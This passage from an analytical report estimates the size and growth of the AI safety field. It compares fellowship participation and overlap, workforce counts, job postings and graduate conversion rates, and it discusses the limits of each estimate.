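People's chances of getting in can change even when the acceptance rate stays constant. Suppose 1,000 people make five applications each for 150 places. The acceptance rate is 3%, and 15% of the people get in. If places double to 300 and the same people make ten applications each, the rate is still 3%, but 30% of them get in. Telling whether entry has become harder would require matching applicants across programs. According to the rejection post, a shared database of applicants is under development but not yet public.

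A low acceptance rate doesn't show that every place was full, either. Zurek found that most governance programs received plenty of applications but at least a few left places empty, and she suggests that those few may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. If a program with 30 places and 1,000 applications admits only 20 people, its acceptance rate falls from 3% to 2%, which makes it look more oversubscribed even though a third of its places are empty.

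A falling acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the people admitted are getting better. When a MATS organiser mentioned the program's falling rate in a discussion of fellows' quality, a critic replied that a lower rate was also to be expected if more people were applying for the prestige or the highly paid jobs that might follow. Telling which explanation is right would require evidence about the fellows' later work, which application counts can't provide.

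## People who attended several programs

Zurek's estimate and the tally of individual programs may each count some people two or three times. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from Christopher Clay, who compiled 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships during a summer research project. He went through the profiles by hand and could include only people who had posted their fellowship on LinkedIn.

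Clay chose nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and called the selection somewhat arbitrary. MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, IAPS and PIBBSS focus mainly on research. Talos, which covers European AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, put more emphasis on placing people with employers. The ninth belongs to Apart, a research organisation.

He estimated that he had found a third to a half of all alumni. The upper end looks about right for MATS and Pivotal. His 218 MATS profiles are 49% of the 446 alumni MATS had by January 2026, and his 67 Pivotal profiles are 52% of the 129 people in Pivotal's first seven cohorts. His coverage was higher than these figures if some of those people joined after he searched.

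The missing alumni may differ from the ones Clay found. A commenter on his post suggested that people who have left the field may stop listing a fellowship their new employers wouldn't recognise, while senior people may remove it to avoid unwanted messages. If many of the missing alumni have left the field, Clay's overlap figures mainly describe those who stayed, as does his rough finding that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety.

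### Who took a second fellowship

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one fellowship besides the one Clay was looking up. Eighty had done another one before it and 72 had done another one after it, so 13 people must be in both groups.

| Fellowship | Alumni found | Did one before | Did one after | Did another at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 | 15 | 45 (20.6%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 | 12 | 24 (20.3%) |
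| ERA | 84 | 8 | 17 | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 | 10 | 17 (25.4%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 | 12 | 20 (32.3%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 | 9 | 11 (21.2%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 | 3 | 8 (25.8%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 (4.8%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
| **Sum of the rows** | **665** | **91** | **78** | **155** |
| **Clay's total** | **647** | **80** | **72** | **139 (21.5%)** |

ERA's alumni were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. At MATS it was the other way round. Clay concluded that ERA feeds into other fellowships, which surprised him because ERA is about as competitive as most of them. One commenter, speaking from experience as an applicant, considered MATS and GovAI more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos. The table fits that ranking, but at GovAI, Pivotal and Talos the "before" and "after" figures differ by only one to three people.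 The "after" figures are also minimums, since recent participants have had little time to do another fellowship.

Clay also counted people who went directly from one program to another, in either direction. Thirteen moved between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Another 13 moved between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. "Another fellowship" therefore includes part-time programs and at least one bootcamp that are not among his nine programs.

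Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of alumni went on to another fellowship. Commenters compared the practice to doing several internships, or to a career change that takes some people three months and others six. People also return to the same program, which affects a headcount too, and Clay's columns probably leave these repeats out. One commenter found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

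### Where the numbers don't add up

The program rows add up to 665 people, 18 more than Clay's total, probably because he listed some people under two programs but counted them once in the total. Everyone listed twice has done another fellowship, so the sum of the last column should also be 18 too high. It is 16 too high, which suggests that double listing accounts for nearly all of the difference.

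However, the 18 double listings don't cover everyone who attended more than one program. Six of the ten strongest links on Clay's list each connect two of his nine programs, and together they account for 43 direct moves. If he had listed everyone under every program they attended, each move would have added one to the sum of the rows, so the sum would exceed the total by at least 43, not 18. At least 25 of the moves therefore involve someone listed under only one of the two programs.

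The problem is clearest for IAPS. Clay found nine links between IAPS and GovAI, but only four of his 12 IAPS alumni (33%) had done another fellowship. Even if all four had been at GovAI, five more people with IAPS on their profiles are missing from the IAPS row. Clay probably found them through GovAI. Adding them would bring the row to 17 people, nine of whom (53%) had done another fellowship. That share would be too high, because this check can only find missing people who took a second program. Neither 33% nor 53% is a reliable overlap rate for IAPS.

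GovAI's row has a similar gap. Its links with ERA, IAPS, Talos and Pivotal total 33, but the row contains only 15 people with an earlier fellowship and 12 with a later one, which allows at most 27 direct moves if each person did GovAI once. Some GovAI alumni may be missing, or some of the link counts may be wrong. GovAI's three largest counts, 13, 9 and 7, are the same as those for MATS, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Checking would require the raw dataset.

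### From participations to people

If the average number of participations per person is known, the correction for double counting is

unique participants = participations ÷ average participations per person

For example, 2,000 participations would represent about 1,818 people at an average of 1.1 programs per person, about 1,538 at 1.3 and 1,250 at 1.6. These averages are invented to show how much the number of people depends on them.

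Clay's data imply an average of at least 1.23 programs per person. His 647 people each did one fellowship, and the before and after columns add at least 152 more, for a total of at least 799 participations. At that average, 2,000 participations would be about 1,620 people. But the average covers the careers so far of people who did one of nine late-stage fellowships, not everyone who took any program in 2026.

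His search method may also have made the overlap look larger than it is, because someone who did both ERA and GovAI could turn up in a search for either, while someone who did only ERA could turn up in just one. Profiles that leave out programs lower the average, and the published figures don't show which error is larger.

Overlap is larger over a career than within a year. Mara, the invented student with three participations, took one program in each of three calendar years. Each yearly total correctly includes her once, but the sum of the three totals includes her three times. If everyone followed her route, the average number of participations per person would be 1.0 for any single year and 3.0 for the whole period.

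Some people take several programs in one year. In 2026, someone could have finished ARENA's first run on 6 February, taken SPAR from 16 February to 16 May and then joined Pivotal's summer cohort in June. Nobody could have worked full-time at both Pivotal and GovAI that summer, because their dates overlapped. Most people who attend several programs in a year therefore probably combine a fellowship with a bootcamp or a part-time program. Clay's published table has no dates, so it can't be used to calculate an average for a single year.

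### Courses and bootcamps missing from profiles

As Clay warned, LinkedIn profiles often omit less competitive programs, and someone who has been through MATS has little reason to list a one-week reading course. Neither BlueDot, which has trained more than 10,000 people, nor ML4Good appears among Clay's ten strongest links. He may not have treated either as a fellowship, which would affect the overlap figure in the same way.

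*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a critique of ARENA's format, includes one person's account of taking part in ML4Good, SPAR, ARENA, Algoverse and BlueDot within about a year and a half. These five don't include programs where the same person taught or led a project. None of the five is among Clay's nine fellowships, so a search for alumni of those fellowships would have missed this person. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* quotes an anonymous respondent who, after MATS, joined AI Safety Camp and finished an introductory fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, neither of which is among Clay's nine.

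These are single cases, so they don't give a rate, but they suggest that an average including courses and bootcamps would be well above 1.23. For instance, if half of Clay's 647 people had also taken one course that he didn't count, the average would be about 1.73.

### Estimating people who appear on neither list

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to people who appear in more than one set of records. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* recommends at least two lists and preferably more.

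Suppose program A has 100 participants, program B has 80, and 20 people are on both lists. A quarter of B's participants also attended A. If B's participants are typical of the population, A must have reached a quarter of everyone, so the population is 400:

estimated population = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both lists = (100 × 80) ÷ 20 = 400

The two lists together contain 160 different people, which leaves an estimated 240 on neither. For small samples, statisticians often use the Chapman adjustment, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives a total of about 389 people.

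The 400 are people who could have attended either program, and some may never have attended any program. The method wouldn't directly give the total number of people who have passed through entry programs.

It also depends on conditions that these programs rarely meet. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which matched hospital records with reports of drug reactions, gives six. Both lists must use the same definition of a case and cover the same period and place. Everyone must have the same chance of appearing, and nobody may enter or leave the population. The matches must be complete and correct, and appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other.

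The last condition fails when one program prepares people for another. SPAR and ARENA both prepare people for MATS, and ARENA also advertises that its alumni have gone on to LASR Labs and Pivotal. In the example, suppose A prepares its participants so well that they take 40 of B's 80 places instead of 20. The formula then gives (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200, although the population is still 400, because it uses A's share of B's places, now half, as A's share of the whole population.

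Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people who reach a second list by referral "precaptured". They compare these people to fish that a researcher sets aside from one catch and adds to the next. They simulated a population of 200,000 with three lists, in which 20% of the people on one list and 30% of those on another reached the third by referral. A model that assumed the lists were independent estimated 154,400. The usual model for linked lists came closer, with an estimate of 173,800, but 200,000 was still outside its margin of error.

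More lists don't solve the problem unless the analyst knows how people move between them. Jones and colleagues found four models that fitted their simulated data equally well, with estimates from 141,000 to 198,900. Choosing the highest estimate, which was nearly right, required knowing about the referrals. In a second simulation, which combined referrals with other links between the lists, the usual model gave an estimate of 306,500 people when there were 200,000. The estimate is therefore reliably too low for two programs linked mainly by referral, but not for every combination of lists.

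Unequal chances of admission also tend to lower the estimate. Persistent or well-qualified people are more likely to appear on any fellowship's list, so two lists share more names than they would by chance. In summer 2026, for example, previous applicants made up 26% of MATS applicants but 46% of those whom mentors ranked. Clashing dates raise the estimate because fewer people can attend both programs. The summer cohorts of Pivotal and GovAI would share no names, so the formula would divide by zero.

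*Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* found that a small overlap makes the estimate unstable. If the invented lists of 100 and 80 people shared four names, the estimate would be 2,000. With three shared names it would be about 2,667, and with five it would be 1,600.

The method might work better for comparing two records of the same program. If a fellowship published 50 names, a LinkedIn search found 40 alumni, and 25 people were on both lists, the estimate would be 80 alumni, and the search would have found half of them. This would test Clay's guess about his coverage without using a feeder program. The estimate would still be too low if people who keep their names off public lists also avoid LinkedIn.

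### Obstacles to matching records

The programs have no shared identifier for participants. MATS has an internal one, which links a person's records across cohorts even after analysts remove the names. It shows people with more than one application in every cohort from the sixth to the tenth, ranging from three people in the seventh to 24 in the eighth. Other programs cannot look up that identifier in their own records.

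Programs can also ask applicants about their history, but small errors can spoil the answers. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the summer 2026 application form swapped two sets of follow-up questions. Applicants who said they had done a research program saw the questions about courses, and those who had taken a course saw the ones about research programs. As a result, the names of earlier programs are reliable only for people who ticked both boxes. With over 2,000 applicants, the form could otherwise have been one of the best records of overlap in the field.

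Names can be used instead, but people shorten or change them, and different people can have the same name. Each missed match raises the population estimate. In the first example, missing five of the 20 names that appear on both lists would raise it from 400 to 533. Health researchers often work without names. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews nine capture-recapture studies, including one that matched influenza patients by hospital, sex, age and admission date. That study allowed ages to differ by a year and dates by up to a week. Fellowship records might include a university, a degree and a graduation year, but these would be the same for many applicants from the same department.

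Better matching requires more personal information, which participants may not have agreed to let programs share. Clay gives access to his raw data person by person, and asks people outside the major AI safety organisations to explain why they want it. Organisers could use a shared secret key to convert email addresses into codes, and compare only the codes. This would miss people who applied to one program with a university address and another with a personal one, and anyone with the key could check whether a known address was in the data.

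An anonymous survey would avoid matching. After the end of a year, each program could ask its participants how many entry programs they had taken in that year. Adding up one divided by each answer would give the number of people, because someone who took three programs would answer three times and add a third each time. Suppose two people took one program each and a third took three. The five answers would be 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the total would be 1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓, or three people. Dividing the five participations by the average answer, 2.2, would give only about 2.3 people. The method would work only if every program asked about the same list of programs and nearly everyone replied.

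## Estimates of full-time safety roles

Employers keep no shared record of AI safety staff either, so estimates of the workforce start from lists of organisations. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) updated his 2022 count. The two counts are the closest thing to a time series for the whole field.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He recorded when each one started, when it closed (if it had), and how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on safety there. He based the staff numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. He then added up the organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

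His technical list has 629 FTEs, or 604 after excluding three organisations that had closed by 2025. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and Anthropic, with 40. His non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy. He gives its total as 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published table has 489 FTEs at 45 organisations.

| FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
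|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | About 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | About 500 | 71% |
| **Total** | **400** | **About 1,100** | **40%** |

### Why the growth rates disagree

The curve McAleese fitted to the technical totals grows by 21% a year, less than the 26% a year between his two counts. The main reason is that his 2025 model uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it was founded, which raises the early totals and flattens the curve. For example, the model includes 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

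One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what the commenter would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. His 2022 model had roughly assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily. He suggested that this approach might be more realistic, but warned that it would be wrong for organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

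The table below applies both assumptions to his published list of technical organisations.

| Assumption | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size since founding | 56 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| One FTE at founding, then steady growth | 25 | 158 | 604 | 56% |
| McAleese's count at the time | Gap | 300 | 604 | 26% |

Assuming steady growth, the estimate for 2015 is close to the commenter's, but the estimate for 2022 is only about half of McAleese's count for that year. Estimates of annual growth can therefore range from 16% to 56% for the same organisations with the same sizes in 2025.

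The 26% figure is better evidence because it comes from two counts, but they covered different people. The 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and program participants who weren't at any of the listed organisations. The 2025 list has no such group, although it names a few individuals. Leaving out those 80 people gives growth from 220 to 604, or 40% a year. However, the 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 list has 39 that already existed by 2022, so some of the apparent growth must be people who were missed in the first count.

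The non-technical growth rate is even less reliable. Organisations that existed by 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, nearly three times the 100 McAleese counted in 2022. Some of them grew, but he also counted more generously. He put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, at four people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work, which would be about six people. McAleese replied that he could lower the figure.

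McAleese also reports growth of about 30% a year in non-technical FTEs, but he fitted a straight line, which doesn't grow at a constant percentage rate. A line from zero in 2010 to 500 in 2025 adds about 33 people every year, which is 33% growth in 2014 but 7% in 2025.

New organisations are the strongest evidence of growth. Those founded in 2023 or later have 243 technical and 195 non-technical FTEs, or 438 in total. Three government bodies account for 135 of these: the UK institute with 75 across the two lists, the European AI Office with 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with 10. The 438 includes some people who only changed jobs. For instance, McAleese ends MIRI's technical entry of 10 FTEs in 2024 and starts a non-technical entry of five that year for its advocacy work.

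McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and his later estimate of 604 was 25% higher. The model's starting point was too low, probably because it covered only the listed organisations. Working back from 484 at the model's growth rate of 28% a year gives about 230 people in 2022. Starting from 300 people, the same rate would have given 629 in 2025, so the growth rate does not explain the gap. The comparison is a weak test of the model because the same person made both estimates and the later one includes organisations missing from the earlier list.

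### Objections to the 2025 count

The low numbers for the large AI companies surprised readers. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. McAleese said he had based his estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He accepted that he could be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

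Later figures suggest that estimates depend heavily on which teams are counted. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news report from Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI in spring 2026, attributes that number to Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board. McAleese's figure for OpenAI was 25, with 15 people in technical roles and 10 in governance. Kolter's description included the team that writes rules for how models should behave and teams that carry out investigations, as well as the alignment and preparedness teams. OpenAI may have hired many safety staff in the meantime, but hiring alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

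In March 2026, the journalist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that four AI companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists have 110 FTEs across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Replacing those 110 with Olson's 373 would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,360, although the two figures cover different sets of companies and hers is half a year newer.

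The lists also treat companies unevenly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have 10 people on the non-technical list, but Anthropic isn't on it. One commenter could see a reason to include either all the leading companies or none, and McAleese said he would add more.

Smaller entries can be wrong by a factor of two. McAleese's central estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley was 25 people in 2022, and his 2025 list has 10. Someone from the centre put its technical staff at about 18 and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. Another reader noticed that Apart was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called this a mistake, and the corrected list has one row with 30.

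A commenter raised the more basic objection that McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations instead of people doing AI safety work. A university researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods should count as half a full-time equivalent, but is left out if their research group isn't listed. McAleese agreed that he was using employment at these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. The estimate also includes some staff at the listed organisations who do other work, which makes it too high, but the commenter expected the omissions to have a larger effect.

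Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen as he revised them. His 2022 model had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 model has more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the current count is probably 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

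McAleese attributed the higher numbers to a longer list of organisations and the new assumption about their size. The assumption alone is enough to explain the change for 2016. His 2025 list gives 108 people for that year if every organisation already had its present size, but only about 34 if each grew steadily from one person. The revision therefore doesn't support an undercount as large as the reader suggested. His list for 2022 has grown from about 20 organisations to 39, which is better evidence that some are still missing.

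### Other estimates

Benjamin Hilton (2023) of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that there were about 400 FTEs in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He excluded people still training for a role. His estimate is sometimes attributed to Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, who made a simpler one in 2022. Todd assumed about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese's constant-size model gives 110 for 2017, further evidence that the model overestimates the early years.

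Hilton combined three methods. The first used AI Watch, a public database of people and their positions at organisations in the field. The second adapted an estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science. The third was McAleese's 2022 count, with slightly different categories.

| Method | Technical (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
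|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** |

A geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so one very high estimate raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400. His total matches McAleese's for 2022, but the match is weak confirmation because McAleese's count was one of the three inputs.

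The estimates of technical roles differ by a factor of three, and the highest comes from the method that included academics most broadly. The database method can undercount, because AI Watch may lack some organisations, or overcount, because it can still list people after they leave. Of its 9,061 positions, 6,172 have no end date.

Counting support staff changes the estimates even more. Hilton estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the figure is little more than a guess. Adding them to the 400 gives about 1,200 for 2022, slightly more than McAleese's total for 2025, so comparing the two totals would suggest that the field had shrunk.

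80,000 Hours has since estimated that a few thousand people are focused on the most important challenges from AI. That could be consistent with McAleese's 1,100 if it includes more academics, support staff and company employees, but "a few thousand" is too imprecise to calculate growth from. None of the 2026 figures appears to be a full count of the field. The table shows which groups each estimate covers.

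| Estimate | Academics | Government | Operations and support | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022: 400 | Listed groups and some others | No separate figure | Mostly left out | Included |
| Hilton, 2022: 400 | Included, partly by share of research | No separate figure | Separate estimate of 800 | Partly included |
| McAleese, 2025: 1,100 | About 130 technical FTEs in university groups | 135 at three large bodies | Some, such as staff of training programs | A few named people |
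| Olson, 2026: 373 | Left out | Left out | Safety staff only | Left out |

### Vacancies and new roles

Job advertisements are more up to date than workforce counts. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for roles that it thinks could help with serious global problems. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%. The monthly number rose during 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025.

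From 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, the board had 3,654 AI safety and security postings. Subtracting the number expected from the 2023 and 2024 averages leaves about 1,800 from January 2025 onwards, or roughly 125 a month. This estimate assumes that both sets of figures use the same definition of AI roles. If they do, growth in postings slowed to about 19% after 2024.

Part of the increase may come from how 80,000 Hours runs the board. The organization acknowledges that it got better at adding jobs over the years, and that as a nonprofit it may find openings at other nonprofits more easily than elsewhere. In 2026 it also removed mid-career and senior roles that had little to do with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). That change would have raised the AI share of the board even if no employer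 had created a job.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter by Conor Barnes, reports that the board had more than 300 AI safety roles open at the time. With about 125 new postings a month, a typical role would stay up for a little over two months, so adding twelve monthly snapshots of open roles would count most of them at least twice.

Some vacancies also replace people who have left, so they don't add to the number of roles. If an organisation of 100 people loses 20 and hires 30, it has filled 30 vacancies but grown by only 10. The share of staff who leave can be much larger. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's account that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. If OpenAI had replaced all of them, it would have advertised many safety jobs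 without increasing the total.

One new job can create several vacancies when people move within the field. Suppose an AI company creates a research post and hires someone from a nonprofit, which then hires a recent fellow as a replacement. The two employers have advertised two jobs, but the workforce has grown by one person.

Advertisements also don't match hires one for one. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers can advertise the same role twice, and they fill some jobs without advertising, especially senior ones. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much.

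Many of the jobs also fall outside the workforce estimates. Of 645 postings on the board from large AI companies between March 2023 and March 2026, 314 asked for information security skills and 239 for research skills; some asked for both. Someone who protects a company's servers may help keep a dangerous model from being stolen, but McAleese's count of technical safety teams would probably leave that person out. The companies' own vacancy totals would be a much worse measure of safety roles. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%.

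McAleese's total rose by about 700 FTEs in three years, while the board listed 3,654 jobs over a similar period, more than five for every role added. The UK AI Security Institute started in 2023, so all its hiring took place after McAleese's first count. The board had listed 215 jobs there by March 2026, but McAleese listed only 75 people there in 2025. The institute may have grown since then, and his figure may have been low, but it would need 215 safety staff for every posting to have been a new role.

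## Program graduates compared with new roles

Comparing entry programs with the job market requires knowing what share of their graduates go on to work on AI safety. Published rates range from about 35% to 80%, but each is based on a different definition of working on AI safety.

| Program | People followed | Who counts as working on AI safety | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | 342 people offered places | Anyone working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later | 36% |
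| MATS, first four programs | 72 survey respondents | People in alignment or control jobs and internships, and independent researchers | 78% |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | A cohort of 36 | People working full-time on AI safety within five months | 61% |
| MATS, all programs before 2025 | Alumni; number not given | People working on "AI safety/security" | 80% |
| Clay's nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Anyone Clay judged to be working in AI safety | 80% |
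| Anthropic Fellows | Past cohorts; number not given | Only people who joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety | Over 35% |

Only BlueDot recorded what people were doing beforehand. It judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for everyone online, sent out a survey and found 123 working in the field. (BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 is 36% of 342.) The increase was 105 people, but 85 of them had said when they applied that they wanted a career in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

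The course had a conversion rate of 36% and a net increase of 31%, but BlueDot credits it with moving at most about 6% of its students into the field. The 6% is a judgement, because BlueDot had no comparison group, though the 108 applicants who received no offer could have provided a rough one.

MATS gave its 80% figure in a call for applications, without defining safety or security work. It discloses more about the limits of its surveys. The 72 people who answered the survey in *MATS alumni impact analysis* were 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. The share of all those alumni working on AI safety would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents did so, and 90% if all of them did. The survey's categories also overlap. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), but one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

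MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied, a little over a quarter of them. Adding up the results by cohort gives 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Most respondents would have to be in both groups, so these categories are hard to interpret. Nearly a third of the people in the breakdown had just been in the summer 2025 cohort, which was too recent to reveal much about careers.

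A third of Clay's profiles came from MATS, so his 80% is only partly independent support for MATS's figure. When a commenter asked how he defined working in AI safety, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams.

Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself. It says that many more went into full-time safety work elsewhere, so its rate is a minimum for the program. Its definition is the clearest in the table, because an employer knows whom it has hired and for which job.

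### Five applicants for every role?

McAleese put the field at about 1,100 FTEs in 2025. Growth of 25% would add 275 in the following year, and growth of 40%, the rate between his two counts, would add 440. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them took new roles, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 roles, which is 3.6 to 7.3 times as many as the field would add. At least one of the numbers must therefore be wrong or measure something other than what this comparison assumes.

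Repeat participants probably explain little of the difference, since the overlap within one year is smaller than over a career. Students in part-time programs explain much more. SPAR and AI Safety Camp account for about 860 of the expected participations in 2026. People can do either program alongside a degree, and many will still be students when it ends. Arb Research found that only 7.9% of the AI Safety Camp participants it looked up had plausibly changed career direction, so a conversion rate of 10% within a year seems more realistic for these programs than 80%.

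Some participants already work in the field and don't need a new role, including 5% of the people BlueDot accepted in 2022 and a few at ARENA.

Conversion is probably also lower outside MATS. Zurek doubts that the rate for all late-stage fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it could be lower, especially for short or remote programs. A program that admits people less committed to AI safety may lose more of them afterwards.

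People funded by grants can work full-time on AI safety without appearing in McAleese's count, since his 2025 list includes few independent researchers. MATS reported that 33% of the scholars from its spring 2024 extension were doing independent research in the months afterwards, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Independent research may often be temporary. MATS had roughly 300 alumni from before 2025. If 80% of them work in the field, that is about 240 people, and MATS says more than 200 of its alumni in the field work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and other organisations.

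If a tenth of the workforce left each year, replacing them would create 110 vacancies on top of the 440 new roles. But departures can't explain the whole difference. For the field to take on 1,600 newcomers and grow by only 440, 1,160 people would have to leave in a year, which is more than the total McAleese counted.

The workforce may be larger than McAleese's estimate. If at least 120 of Anthropic's fellows had finished and 35% were hired, that would be at least 42 hires, more than the 40 technical safety staff he recorded for the whole company. Anthropic may have grown a lot since his count, but an undercount is also likely. The undercount would have to be very large to explain the difference alone, because at a growth rate of 40% the field would need 4,000 people to add 1,600.

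The table combines these explanations, starting with 2,000 graduates and 40% growth. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The rates are assumptions informed by the evidence, not measurements.

| Assumption added | Graduates taking new roles | Roles to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all participations lead to a new role | 1,600 | 440 |
| Each person takes 1.1 programs in the year | 1,450 | 440 |
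| Only 10% of part-time participants take a role | 910 | 440 |
| A tenth of participants already work in the field | 820 | 440 |
| Full-time programs other than MATS convert 50% | 610 | 440 |
| A quarter of those roles are grant-funded and missing from the count | 460 | 440 |
| A tenth of the workforce leaves | 460 | 550 |
| The workforce is 50% larger than McAleese's estimate | 460 | 825 |

The difference disappears under assumptions that aren't extreme, but other assumptions bring it back. With 2,500 graduates, the same rates give 610 people taking roles, while 25% growth and a tenth of staff leaving would open only 385 roles at McAleese's estimate of the workforce. Newcomers without a fellowship would also take some of the new roles. If they took half of the 550 roles in the second-to-last row, 275 would remain for 460 graduates.

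The last row may also overcorrect. If the missing half of the workforce is mainly independent researchers, the table subtracts them from the graduates and also adds them to the roles.

Some of these explanations correct the arithmetic, but others restate the shortage of jobs. Counting repeat participants only once fixes a double count. Lowering the conversion rate of full-time programs from 80% to 50%, however, means that hundreds of people don't get a safety job, and some of them will have looked for one. People may also take grants to continue their work because nobody is hiring. Headcounts alone therefore can't show whether the field is training too many people.

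### Kidd's comparison of growth rates

Growth rates avoid some of these problems, because a steady undercount affects every year equally. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that mentor applications to the program were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and scholar applications even faster, while "deployed research talent" was growing by a factor of only 1.25. A copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives higher figures for applications, 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows, but the same figure for deployed talent.

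Kidd's figure of 1.25 is close to the 26% annual growth between McAleese's two counts of technical staff, and Kidd's post links to that analysis. If the figure comes from there, Kidd is comparing applications to one program with employment in the whole field, and his figure has the same weaknesses as McAleese's counts.

If both rates held, applications per deployed researcher would double in just under four years at a growth factor of 1.5, and in just under two years at 1.8. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with MATS's published counts, which grew by factors of 1.23 to 1.52 between comparable cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2026. The comparison is fair evidence that interest in MATS is growing faster than employment, but it doesn't show how many capable people can't find work.

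### Too few founders

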